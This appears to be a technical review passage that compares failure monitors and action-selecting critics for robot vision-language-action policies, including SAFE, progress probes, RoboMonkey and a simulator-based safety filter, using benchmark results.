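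STAC had a clear advantage over novelty detection. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, three novelty scores raised false alarms on every successful rollout, while STAC raised them on 7%.

### Why STAC did worse in later tests

STAC did much worse in later tests on larger policies. Liu and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy, for which guessing would give 0.5, at 0.578 with π0 on LIBERO-10, 0.554 with π0.5 on RoboTwin and 0.506 with Fast-WAM on RoboTwin. On their real robot, it ranged from 0.546 for picking up cubes to 0.721 for stacking plates. Bhardwaj and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.477 with π0.5 on six simulated tasks and an average of 0.45 on a real arm, both no better than guessing.

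The type of failure may explain some of this. Even in the original paper, STAC's balanced accuracy on the covering task was only about 0.53, because it missed most of the failures. Liu and colleagues' published figures imply that in their simulated tests, STAC caught roughly 75% to 94% of failures but raised false alarms on 64% to 79% of successes, although they had set the thresholds to allow between 5% and 25%. One possible reason for the excess is that each simulated setting mixed eight or ten tasks, whereas Agia and colleagues calibrated STAC on one task at a time. A bad threshold can't explain Bhardwaj and colleagues' result, however, because AUROC doesn't use one.

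Too few samples could also make the distances noisy. Liu and colleagues drew 32 chunks per decision, the same number as Agia and colleagues used for the box and the cloth, who drew 256 for PushT and the chair. Yet more samples may not help. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested STAC-Single, a version that compares only one chunk from each decision, and they note that it had beaten the sampled version in an earlier reproduction. In their own tests, its AUROC over the first quarter of a rollout was between 0.62 and 0.78 for three VLAs. One of these was π0.5, which Bhardwaj and colleagues used, so the type of policy can't fully explain the poor results either.

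The distance measure seems to matter more. With π0.5 on simulated kitchen tasks, Huang and colleagues found that maximum mean discrepancy on sampled chunks had an early AUROC of 0.57 on one group of tasks and 0.52 on another, while plain squared differences gave 0.61 and 0.68. The time between plans also matters. On PushT, STAC detected 95% of failures when the robot executed eight steps before planning again but only 61% when it executed two, because the scene had barely changed between plans. Results also vary by task even with the same policy, as Seligmann and colleagues found with X-VLA.

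Sampling is also slow with a large policy. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a decision took 224 milliseconds with STAC and 67 without it, although Agia and colleagues describe STAC's overhead as negligible.

### ActProbe: consistency without extra samples

ActProbe still compares successive plans but uses only the chunks that the policy has already produced. It calculates two numbers at each decision. The consistency error is the average squared difference between the old and new plans over their shared steps. The magnitude is the norm of the current chunk, treated as one long vector. It is useful because unusually large corrections often come before a failure. Because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, its plans don't overlap, so ActProbe compares each action with the previous one.

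A network with about 24,000 parameters combines these numbers with the elapsed time and an encoding of the written instruction and outputs a probability of failure. This adds about 3 milliseconds per decision. Unlike STAC, ActProbe needs failed rollouts for training.

Over the first quarter of a rollout, ActProbe's AUROC averaged 0.76 across nine tests, compared with 0.71 for SAFE-MLP. On tasks absent from the training data, its lead was 9 percentage points. Some of this lead may come from ActProbe receiving the elapsed time as an input. If failed rollouts run until the time limit, a quarter of a failed rollout lasts longer than a quarter of a successful one.

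The real-robot test was less convincing. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on a simulated arm and then used it, without retraining, on a humanoid robot picking up a pear and a milk carton. It classified 11 of 24 rollouts correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE-MLP and 1 for STAC-Single. They present this as successful transfer, but either always raising an alarm or never raising one, whichever was right more often, would have been correct on at least 12.

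ActProbe worked better as a training aid. The researchers fine-tuned GR00T, a VLA, by reinforcement learning on one simulated task and stopped attempts early when ActProbe predicted failure. The policy reached the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer environment steps. A false alarm does little harm here because it only ends a practice attempt early.

### Progress judges trained on robot videos

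Robometer is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on robot videos to estimate task progress. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on their own rollouts and raised an alarm when its estimate fell too far behind the usual progress of successful rollouts. Its balanced accuracy was 0.739 with OpenVLA and 0.831 with π0, almost the same as the 0.744 and 0.838 of ReAP's detector, which uses only the current images. Each check took 109 milliseconds, far less than GPT-4o's 14 seconds but about 11 times as long as ReAP's detector. Robometer also gave some failed rollouts high progress scores.

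Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose own monitor decodes progress from the policy's activations, found that fine-tuning greatly improved Robometer. Without fine-tuning, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.779 and detected 33% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. After fine-tuning on both successes and failures, it had an AUROC of 0.922 and detected 72%. However, this fine-tuning requires collecting failures, which Sentinel's prompt-based judge was meant to avoid.

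### Code-as-Monitor: writing the check as a program

In Code-as-Monitor, a vision-language model writes the check as a program, which then runs during the task. For a robot carrying a full cup, such a program could track points on the rim and raise an alarm if the cup tilts by more than 20 degrees. This avoids waiting for a large model to interpret each new image, and an engineer can read the rule before the robot moves. But the program can detect only the problems its rules cover, so the tilt rule would miss a robot that carries a level cup to the wrong table. The program also depends on accurate tracking.

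## Reading failure from inside the policy network: SAFE and progress probes

Sentinel uses a policy's plans and video. A large policy also computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns a camera image into a plan. The policy has to choose different motions depending on whether the gripper is holding the cup, so its activations probably reflect whether it is. If so, a very small network, or even a single weighted sum of the activations, could serve as the critic. VLA-FAIL also uses activations, but only to measure how unusual they are. The monitors below learn which activation patterns are associated with failure or progress.

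Monitors such as SAFE-MLP reuse computation the policy has already done, whereas an external value function such as ValueFormer needs its own image network. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a decision took 67 milliseconds with or without SAFE-MLP. However, the engineer needs access to the policy's internals, and the score changes only when the policy runs.

### SAFE: one detector for many tasks

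Most earlier detectors were specific to one task, which doesn't suit a policy that follows arbitrary written instructions. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one detector on many tasks at once. They first made a two-dimensional plot of the activations of π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs actions as a series of tokens. Failed rollouts of different tasks ended up in the same region. In one example, the activations entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

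SAFE takes the activations of the policy's last layer, just before the network turns them into an action, and combines them into one vector e per decision. SAFE-MLP passes each vector through a small network g, squashes the result to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function σ, and adds up the results so far:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

For a failed rollout, the loss sums t − s_t over all steps, which pushes every term in s_t toward 1. For a successful rollout, it sums s_t, which pushes every term toward 0. SAFE-LSTM instead uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and outputs a score s_t between 0 and 1 at each step. Its loss is −log s_t at each step of a failure and −log(1 − s_t) at each step of a success.

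Engineers only have to label whole rollouts, but the flawless beginning of a failed rollout is then labeled a failure too, which is the same problem as on the sandwich line. Suppose the same opening view precedes failure in 3 of 10 rollouts, all weighted equally. SAFE-LSTM's loss is lowest at a score of 0.3, the actual failure rate. SAFE-MLP's loss is linear in each step's term, so it is lowest at 0, and would be lowest at 1 if 6 of the 10 had failed. SAFE-MLP also gives the most weight to the earliest steps, which are the least informative about the outcome. Each term is included in every later total, so in a 100-step rollout the first term counts 100 times in the loss and the last counts once.

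The alarm threshold varies over time and is set by conformal calibration on successful rollouts, as in FAIL-Detect. Gu and colleagues calibrated it on tasks from the training set, so the bound on false alarms doesn't strictly apply to new tasks, whose rollouts aren't exchangeable with the calibration rollouts.

In the main simulated test, the researchers trained SAFE on seven of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on all ten, using three different splits. They ran a reproduction of π0 in a second simulator, SimplerEnv. Each SAFE cell shows the AUROC on seen tasks, then on unseen ones.

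| Policy and benchmark | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Best other score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727, 0.735 | 0.702, 0.725 | 0.695 (nearest neighbors) |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901, 0.804 | 0.930, 0.845 | 0.853 (STAC) |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735, 0.733 | 0.770, 0.711 | 0.752 (spread of sampled gripper actions) |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.895, 0.848 | 0.889, 0.801 | 0.747 (logpZO) |

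SAFE-MLP had the best average on unseen tasks, 0.780, but its lead came mostly from SimplerEnv. On LIBERO-10 alone, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.757, SAFE-LSTM averaged 0.760, and a nearest-neighbor score, which measures only how close the activations are to stored examples, averaged 0.748. The information about failure seems to be in the activations, and the choice of scorer seems to matter less.

The probabilities that OpenVLA assigns to its action tokens were much less useful for detecting failure. Four scores based on them had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54 on unseen tasks.

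The "unseen" tasks were new only to the detector, since the policies had already been fine-tuned on LIBERO. The test therefore doesn't measure how well SAFE would do on tasks that are also new to the policy. Gu and colleagues cite success rates of 30% to 60% for VLAs on such tasks, where a monitor would be most valuable.

### SAFE's uneven results in later tests

When Liu and colleagues compared SAFE with ReAP, SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.869 with π0 on LIBERO-10 to 0.559 with Fast-WAM on RoboTwin, not far above guessing. SAFE-LSTM's ranged from 0.871 to 0.528. On a real robot, SAFE-MLP scored 0.892 for stacking plates but only 0.681 for picking up cubes.

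The policy may explain part of this variation. Liu and colleagues plotted OpenVLA's activations, much as Gu and colleagues had done for π0-FAST, and found little separation between success and failure. ReAP's detector features separated them better. The implementation also matters. Another team got a balanced accuracy of 0.823 from SAFE-MLP with OpenVLA on familiar LIBERO-10 tasks, compared with 0.687 in Liu and colleagues' test. That team averaged the activations over all of OpenVLA's layers instead of using only the last one, and allowed higher false-alarm rates when setting thresholds.

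### Hide-and-Seek: finding where a failure starts

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to fix SAFE's labels. They used GPT-5.2 to mark where each failure began in videos of failed rollouts. On average, failure began 40% of the way through OpenVLA's rollouts and 48% through π0's. SAFE therefore labels a long stretch of normal behavior as failure in a typical failed rollout.

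Hide-and-Seek still learns only from rollouts labeled as successes or failures, but it doesn't assume that every step of a failure looks bad. Its detector is a small recurrent network, and its first loss compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one:

max(0, m − highest score in failure + highest score in success)

With a margin m of 1, a failed rollout whose score peaks at 0.7 and a successful one whose score peaks at 0.3 give a loss of 0.6. Training raises the first peak and lowers the second, and the peaks can occur wherever the two kinds of rollout differ most.

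The second loss takes the largest jump in the score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after the jump above the average before it. If a failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, the jump comes at the fourth step, and the averages before and after are 0.13 and 0.65. This only works once the first loss has produced a meaningful jump, so Park and colleagues add the second loss after 50 rounds of training. The second loss alone gave a balanced accuracy of about 0.6.

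The estimated starting points averaged 42% of the way through the rollout for OpenVLA and 47% for π0, very close to GPT-5.2's averages, though individual starting points may still differ. GPT-5.2's marks seem reasonable, since four human raters agreed with them in 91% of their ratings.

The table shows balanced accuracy on familiar tasks, then on unseen ones. VLABench is another simulated benchmark. The last two rows come from a real xArm 6.

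| Policy and test | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.670, 0.686 | 0.823, 0.775 | 0.852, 0.834 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.774, 0.609 | 0.870, 0.801 | 0.885, 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.629, 0.484 | 0.788, 0.641 | 0.856, 0.713 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.723, 0.714 | 0.992, 0.797 | 0.966, 0.914 |
| π0.5, real kitchen objects | 0.846, 0.595 | 0.784, 0.878 | 0.968, 0.972 |

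Hide-and-Seek was more accurate than SAFE-MLP in nine of the ten comparisons, usually by less than 10 percentage points. Park and colleagues report gains of about 19 points from replacing uniform labels, but the uniform-label detector in that test, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 on OpenVLA, was weaker than SAFE-MLP.

The bigger practical difference is in timing. On LIBERO-10, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before GPT-5.2's marks by an average of 2% to 8% of the rollout. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after the marks in three of four settings, and on unseen OpenVLA tasks they were late by 27% of the rollout. Park and colleagues attribute the delay to SAFE-MLP's running total, which takes time to build up.

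### Progress probes: how far behind is the robot?

SAFE and Hide-and-Seek both need failed rollouts. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by reading progress from the activations instead of failure. For each moment t in a successful demonstration of length T, the label is the fraction of the task that remains:

ζ = 1 − t/T

The label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and nobody has to annotate anything. The probe is a linear regression, ζ̂ = w·z + b, where z is the activation vector of one layer in π0.5's vision-language network, averaged over its tokens. It has about 2,000 parameters. The monitor compares the decoded value with what an average successful rollout would have left at that time:

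lag = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ)

Here μ is the average length of a successful rollout. The monitor raises an alarm when the lag exceeds a threshold δ.

Suppose μ is 200 steps and δ is 0.2. At step 60, a healthy rollout should have 0.70 of the task left. If the probe outputs 0.72, the lag is 0.02 and the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose the robot then drops its object at step 80 and the probe's output stays at 0.60. The expected value keeps falling by 0.005 per step, so the lag passes 0.2 just after step 120, 40 steps after the drop. The alarm can come sooner if the probe's output jumps back up, for example because the scene looks like the start of the task again.

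Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 rollouts, half of them failures, from six VLABench tasks. They measured AUROC for whole rollouts, using the highest score in each, and for individual moments, counting every moment after a hand-marked failure as failed. For the unseen tasks, they used the same 20 splits as for logpZO and FIPER. Each AUROC cell shows the result for rollouts, then for moments.

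| Monitor | Trains on failures | All tasks | Unseen tasks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.909, 0.788 | 0.900, 0.794 | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.930, 0.894 | 0.896, 0.866 | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.923, 0.851 | 0.859, 0.803 | 0.18 ms |
| logpZO | No | 0.904, 0.888 | 0.634, 0.571 | 0.17 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.922, 0.830 | Not tested | 550 ms |

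The probe's AUROC for individual moments was 0.788, below SAFE-MLP's 0.894 and fine-tuned Robometer's 0.830. The paper's introduction cites the 0.788 figure but describes the probe as matching or exceeding SAFE and Robometer. For whole rollouts, the probe scored 0.909, slightly below SAFE-MLP's 0.930. Its main strength is on unseen tasks, where it matched SAFE-MLP on whole rollouts without having trained on any failures.

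The probe may do worse on individual moments because a lag takes time to build up. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of successful rollouts, the probe caught 19% of failures by the middle of the rollout and 64% by the end. SAFE-LSTM caught 37% by the middle and 72% by the end.

The probe is about 20,000 times faster than Robometer, counting only the probe's own arithmetic, since the policy has to compute the activations anyway. It is also faster than SAFE, but the difference doesn't matter in practice because both take a tiny fraction of the policy's own computing time. Robometer also has a second output, which is designed to estimate whether the task is complete, not to warn of trouble along the way. As an alarm, that output was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.514 before fine-tuning and 0.505 afterward.

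On a real Franka arm, the results are harder to interpret. With all six tasks in the training data, the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe at individual moments, the highest in the comparison. But the six per-task figures for the probe average only 0.72, below logpZO's 0.76. The probe's average depends heavily on one task, pouring coffee beans, where it scored 0.26, far worse than guessing. It scored 0.84 there when the task was absent from its training data. If 0.26 is a misprint for 0.62, the average would be 0.78, as reported. On unseen tasks, the probe clearly led, scoring 0.81 to logpZO's 0.69. Each task had only 20 test rollouts.

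### Slow successes and failures on schedule

Even a perfect progress probe will raise false alarms on slow successes. In the example above, μ is 200 steps and δ is 0.2. If a robot works steadily and finishes in 300 steps, the correct decoded value at step t is 1 − t/300, so the lag is t/200 − t/300 = t/600. The lag passes 0.2 just after step 120, which is also when the alarm came for the robot that had dropped its object.

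This error doesn't depend on the robot working at a steady pace. When a robot finishes at step T, the correct decoded value is 0 and the lag is T/μ − 1, so any success longer than (1 + δ)μ, or 240 steps here, must trigger an alarm. Raising δ to 0.6 would let the 300-step success finish without an alarm, but it would delay the alarm for the dropped object from step 120 to about step 200.

The formula also works partly as a timer, so it shares the weakness of any score that grows during a rollout. Even a useless probe that always returned 0.5 would rank the rollouts by length and could have a high AUROC. Comparing the probe with a plain timer would show how much the activations add. Bhardwaj and colleagues did test the same kind of probe on other networks' activations. In that test, probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 on PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0.5 was built from, and 0.93 on π0.5.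 Training on robot actions therefore seems to help, but a network without that training already provides most of the signal.

The opposite error occurs when a robot fails without falling behind schedule. A robot that carries the wrong object to the bowl at normal speed may show no lag. Spilling coffee beans may also produce no lag, because the arm completes its motion on time and the beans occupy only a small part of the image.

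### Controlling for the clock and the task

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, examined whether such probes merely pick up elapsed time or which task is running. "Frozen" means the policy's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. Using 1,400 rollouts from LIBERO-Goal, another set of simulated tasks, they fitted linear probes to the standard discounted labels that Chef Robotics rejected. These labels are 0 throughout a failed rollout.

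The table gives R², the share of the variation in that label that each probe explains. A probe with an R² of 0 does no better than always predicting the average.

| Input to the probe | New rollouts of familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (images only) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (images and text) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
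| Joint and gripper readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Share of the rollout elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Time and task identity alone explain almost none of the variation. DINOv2 and CLIP, which were never trained on robot actions, do nearly as well as the policies, and even a random projection explains much of the variation. Much of what the probe decodes must therefore be visible in the scene and not specific to the policy. π0 was an exception among the policies, with an R² of 0.07 on unseen tasks. Yet SAFE-MLP worked well with π0 in two later tests on LIBERO-10, so a poor linear fit on one benchmark doesn't rule out a useful monitor on another.

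Zhang and colleagues then compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step, so that neither elapsed time nor the task's identity could help the probe. The π0.5 probe gave the higher score to the frame with the higher label in 92% of pairs, averaged over ten versions of the probe, compared with 50% when they shuffled the labels.

This is strong evidence against a simple shortcut, but it doesn't show that the probe predicts failure in advance. At the same time step, one robot may already have dropped its object while the other still holds it, which makes the difference obvious. Some pairs may also contain two successes, one closer to finishing than the other.

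The probe also transferred badly on other benchmarks. On RoboTwin, its R² for π0.5 fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to −0.85 on unseen ones, far worse than predicting the average. By contrast, SAFE and progress probes transferred well on VLABench, although a monitor only has to rank rollouts correctly, which is easier than predicting exact values.

Another test replaced the written instruction and kept the image. The probe should have given a lower score when the instruction no longer matched what the robot was doing. In one version, the original instruction scored higher in only 54% of pairs, and in two others the average score rose slightly after the replacement. A probe like this could easily miss a robot that is skillfully doing the wrong task.

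### A sign of failure need not be its cause

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about failure, but not that the policy uses that information or that the pattern the probe detects makes the robot fail. The pattern may be a result of the failure. If a bad grasp makes the robot drop a cup several steps later, the dropped cup changes the image, which changes the activations and raises the probe's score. The pattern may also come from something that accompanies failure without causing it. If most failures in the training data happened under a dim lamp, a probe could learn to detect dim light, even if the cause was a worn gripper that the operators used only in the evening.

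An engineer could test whether the policy uses the decoded quantity by changing it directly. For a linear probe, replacing the activations z with

z′ = z + c·w/‖w‖²

raises the decoded value by exactly c and leaves every direction at right angles to w unchanged. If the policy's actions stay the same, the policy probably doesn't depend on that direction. If they change, the direction affects behavior, but that still doesn't make it the cause of the original failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention earlier work that steered networks in this way, but they use their own probe only to read progress.

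In a less direct test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 action chunks from π0.5 at each decision, simulated the first five actions of each, and used the probe to help choose one. On a plate-pushing task, this succeeded 44.3% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the policy's usual output and 33.7% for a random choice among the samples. A drawer task showed almost no gain. The selection rule also used the simulator's reward and gave priority to any chunk that completed the task in simulation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the probe's contribution. Even a clear gain from the probe would show only that a separate program can use the activations, not that the policy does.

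An alarm doesn't need to detect the cause of a failure, as long as the sign it detects stays reliable and appears early enough. But the difference between sign and cause matters if engineers retrain a policy to keep its failure score low. The policy could learn to grasp better, or its activations could shift so that the same bad grasps no longer raise the score. Even retraining that doesn't use the score can change the activations enough to make an old probe unreliable.

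## Critics that choose among candidate actions: V-GPS, RoboMonkey and an exact-simulator test

A critic that scores actions can also choose among them. The policy samples several candidate actions, the critic scores each, and the robot executes the one with the best score. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling or test-time selection. It works on a trained policy without retraining, as long as the policy sometimes samples a good action and the critic scores it above the bad ones.

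### V-GPS: re-ranking with a Q-function

*Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) introduced V-GPS (value-guided policy steering), which applies this idea to large robot policies. Its critic is a Q-function that takes a camera image, a written instruction and one proposed action. The critic was trained only on recorded demonstrations, about 45,000 from a WidowX arm and 130,000 from Google's robots.

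The last three steps of each demonstration earn a reward of 0 and all earlier steps earn −1. With γ = 0.98, an action that leads to the final three steps after 10 more has a value of −(1 − 0.98¹⁰)/0.02, or about −9.1, while one that takes 20 has a value of about −16.6. The critic therefore gives higher values to actions that finish the task sooner.

The critic also has to score actions that no demonstrator tried, and an ordinary Q-function may overrate them. Nakamoto and colleagues trained the critic with Cal-QL, which lowers the scores of actions outside the data, but not below the value of a reference policy.

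On a real WidowX arm, V-GPS sampled 50 actions at each step from a small policy called Octo and executed the one with the highest score. Over six tasks, successes rose from 29 to 53 out of 120 attempts. In simulation, the same critic raised the average success rate of each of the five policies tested, though one rose only from 17% to 18%. Nakamoto and colleagues tried several settings in simulation and reported the best for each policy, which probably inflates these gains.

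The largest gains came on a task where the robot had to lift an eggplant over a wall and into a basket. Octo-small succeeded 49% of the time without a critic. The table shows its success rate with critics trained by Cal-QL and by IQL, another way of learning a Q-function from recordings.

| Candidates per step | Cal-QL critic | IQL critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 59% |
| 30 | 81% | 47% |
| 50 | 84% | 42% |
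| 100 | 63% | 35% |

More candidates can make results worse because the robot executes the highest-scoring action, even if the critic has badly overrated it. If scoring errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 10 errors averages about 1.5 and the largest of 100 about 2.5. *FailPoint-X* (2026) found signs of unreliable top scores in a similar system, whose Q-function has two parallel outputs. When the Q-function's choices were replayed, the two outputs agreed on the best of 32 candidates in only 29.1% of cases, and the chosen actions tended to involve larger movements.

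V-GPS is fast with a small policy. Octo-small took 75 milliseconds per step on its own and 120 milliseconds with V-GPS choosing among 50 candidates. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, couldn't yet generate several samples in parallel, so Nakamoto and colleagues had to run the whole policy once for each candidate.

### RoboMonkey: cheap samples and a large verifier

In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) made sampling more efficient and used a much larger critic, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that they call a verifier. They trained it on pairs of actions sampled from a policy in states from the WidowX demonstrations. In each pair, the action closer to the demonstrator's counted as better. This produced 20 million comparisons without human labeling.

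The verifier gives each action a score R, and the main part of its training loss for a pair is:

−log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

The sigmoid function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the better action scores 2 and the worse one 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Reversing the scores raises the loss to 1.31. An extra term makes the score gap reflect how much closer one action was to the demonstration. Each comparison is between two actions in the same state, so the verifier can't reduce its loss just by recognizing difficult states.

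On the real robot, each step goes as follows:

1. OpenVLA samples five actions.
2. RoboMonkey fits a Gaussian distribution to their movements and takes a majority vote on whether to open or close the gripper.
3. It draws 16 new movements from the Gaussian, which takes almost no time.
4. The verifier scores all 16, and the robot executes the best.

The Gaussian could produce bad candidates when a task has two good solutions. If half of the samples move 9 mm left around an obstacle and half move 9 mm right, the Gaussian is centered between them. About a quarter of the new candidates would move less than 3 mm to either side, and the verifier would have to reject them.

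RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of real-robot attempts with unfamiliar objects and instructions, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone and 30% for OpenVLA with V-GPS, though each system had only 40 attempts. On four simulated tasks, RoboMonkey's success rate averaged 47.5%, about 9 percentage points more than OpenVLA's. V-GPS made OpenVLA worse on these tasks, although Nakamoto and colleagues had found a small improvement with a different version of OpenVLA. On the LIBERO-Long benchmark, fine-tuning the verifier as well as the policy raised success from 49.8% to 56.5%.

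Kwok and colleagues also compared the critics on 1,000 recorded states with 64 candidates each. RoboMonkey's choices were 21% closer to the demonstrated action than OpenVLA's usual output, while V-GPS's were 6% closer and got worse beyond eight candidates. This test favors RoboMonkey because its verifier learned to predict closeness to the demonstration. V-GPS learned to predict success, and an action can succeed without resembling the demonstrated one.

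RoboMonkey takes about 650 milliseconds to sample and check 16 candidates on a data-center processor, so the robot can choose only about 1.5 actions per second. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too slow for tasks that need frequent corrections.

### Using an exact simulator as the critic

Higher task success doesn't show whether a critic can tell a safe action from a dangerous one. Thanish Bolla, an independent researcher, tested this in simulation, where he could find out what every candidate would have done. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, counts an episode as unsafe if any of the following happens:

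- The robot moves an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 mm.
- A contact force exceeds 200 newtons.
- The arm hits itself.
- A carried object tilts by more than 15 degrees (30 on LIBERO-10).

The policy proposes a chunk of ten actions (half a second of motion), and the robot executes five before planning again. Before each execution, the filter saves the simulator's state, runs the proposed chunk and restores the state. If the chunk breaks no rule, the robot executes it. Otherwise, the filter simulates 15 more chunks from the policy and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also simulates two fallback motions: lifting the gripper about 2 cm, and lifting it while moving away from the nearest object that isn't part of the task. It uses one of them if that reduces the predicted violations.

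The simulator is an exact world model here, so no learned model could predict the candidates' effects better. With the π0.5 policy, the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial and by 23.5 points on LIBERO-10 (from 70.5% to 94.0%). On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes, the gains were 15.7 and 25.7 points. Two other policies, π0-FAST and SmolVLA, gained between 12.6 and 23.0 points on LIBERO. On three tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, π0.5 gained 30.8 points, mostly from a single task.

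On LIBERO-10, the filter lowered π0.5's task success rate from 88.0% to 83.0% but raised the share of episodes that were both safe and successful from 62.0% to 81.5%.

### Detecting danger without finding the safe action

Bolla then trained six critics to predict whether a chunk would break a rule. The training data were simulated outcomes for all 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions. Five critics received the candidate along with information such as object positions, camera images or the policy's internal features. The sixth received only the state.

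The five critics that received the candidate action detected danger with AUROCs between 0.778 and 0.864 when Bolla pooled the actions from all states. The state-only critic also scored 0.864. But when he compared only the 16 candidates at a single decision, those five critics averaged AUROCs between 0.551 and 0.560, close to guessing. The state-only critic gives every candidate the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5 by definition.

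Suppose a robot can take either of two actions in each of two states, one where its gripper is in open space and one where it is beside a glass.

| State | Action | Outcome | Critic's risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | Left | Safe | 0.1 |
| Open space | Right | Safe | 0.1 |
| Beside the glass | Left | Safe | 0.9 |
| Beside the glass | Right | Knocks over the glass | 0.9 |

The unsafe action scores higher than two of the three safe ones and ties with the third, so the pooled AUROC is 2.5/3, or 0.83. The tie is beside the glass, the only place where the choice matters, so the critic's scores don't help a selector there. With 100 open-space states instead of one, the pooled AUROC would be 0.998. With those 100 states, if the critic rated the safe action beside the glass as slightly riskier than the unsafe one, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.995, even though a selector would knock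 over the glass every time.

A critic like this could work as an alarm because it detects when the robot is in a dangerous state, but its pooled AUROC doesn't show whether it could choose a safer action. This also applies to monitors that score proposed actions. For example, ReAP's action-shuffling test didn't check whether ReAP ranks a policy's own candidates correctly.

The critics may have ranked badly because they saw few useful examples. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) had both safe and unsafe candidates, and all the data came from one policy. When Bolla later retrained critics with between a quarter and all of these 1,641 decisions, ranking improved slightly as more were included. Neither giving these decisions more weight nor using a loss designed for ranking made a measurable difference.

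The critics were somewhat useful for choosing actions. In 104 test decisions where the policy's own choice was unsafe but a safe candidate existed, the best critic picked a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice and 100% for the exact simulator.

Models that predict the future did no better. A learned model of object motion had an AUROC of 0.571 within decisions, and a world model that predicts image features scored about 0.45. Bolla also tested Cosmos Policy, which generates images of the future along with its actions. Its predictions of where disturbed objects would end up had a median error of 6.5 mm, compared with 5.8 mm for assuming that the objects didn't move.

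### The effect of millimeter errors

A real robot would have to estimate object positions from its cameras before it could run the simulation. Bolla therefore added random errors to the positions given to the filter. With a median error of 2.35 mm on LIBERO-Spatial, the filter still detected unsafe proposals with an AUROC of 0.95, but it chose a safe alternative 61% of the time, down from 100%. Choosing at random would have found a safe alternative 28% of the time. In full episodes, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10.

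Part of this loss occurs because position error can make the filter treat the 5 mm rule as already broken. If the error places an unmoved object 6 mm from its starting point, the filter no longer warns when the robot really pushes the object. When Bolla removed this effect, the losses fell to 39% and 21%.

The median error also poorly predicts how well a real vision system would work. A network that estimated object positions from images had a median error of 0.56 mm for objects outside the task, but one estimate in ten was off by more than 3.4 mm. Its errors were even larger for the objects the robot was handling. The safety gain was 6.5 percentage points smaller with this network than with random errors of a similar median size.

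Some of the exact simulator's advantage may be impossible to reproduce on a real robot. With all the safety rules included, a median error of 0.01 mm lowered correct choices on LIBERO-Spatial from 100% to 82%. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction lowered correct choices to between 64% and 69%, a bigger drop than a position error of 9.42 mm caused.

### Two simple fallbacks provide most of the gain

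Bolla also tested each of the filter's two remedies separately with π0.5. One version chose among the policy's candidates but had no fallback motions. The other tried the two fallbacks whenever the proposed chunk was unsafe, without considering other candidates. The table shows approximate gains in the share of safe episodes, calculated from the differences he reports.

| Version | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
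|---|---|---|
| Full filter | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Fallbacks only | 10.7 points | 20.0 points |
| Choice among candidates only | 5.7 points | 14.0 points |

The fallbacks alone provided most of the gain, though they lowered task success on LIBERO-10 by 7 points instead of 5. They still relied on the exact simulator to recognize unsafe chunks and check that each fallback was better. Bolla didn't test whether they would work as well with a learned critic or the other two policies.

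Sampling more candidates can't replace a fallback. On LIBERO-Spatial, 43% of the decisions where π0.5 proposed an unsafe action had no safe action among 64 candidates. Bolla examined 106 decisions with no safe candidate among 16. Drawing new samples helped in only 6% of these cases, while holding the arm still before resampling helped in 66%.

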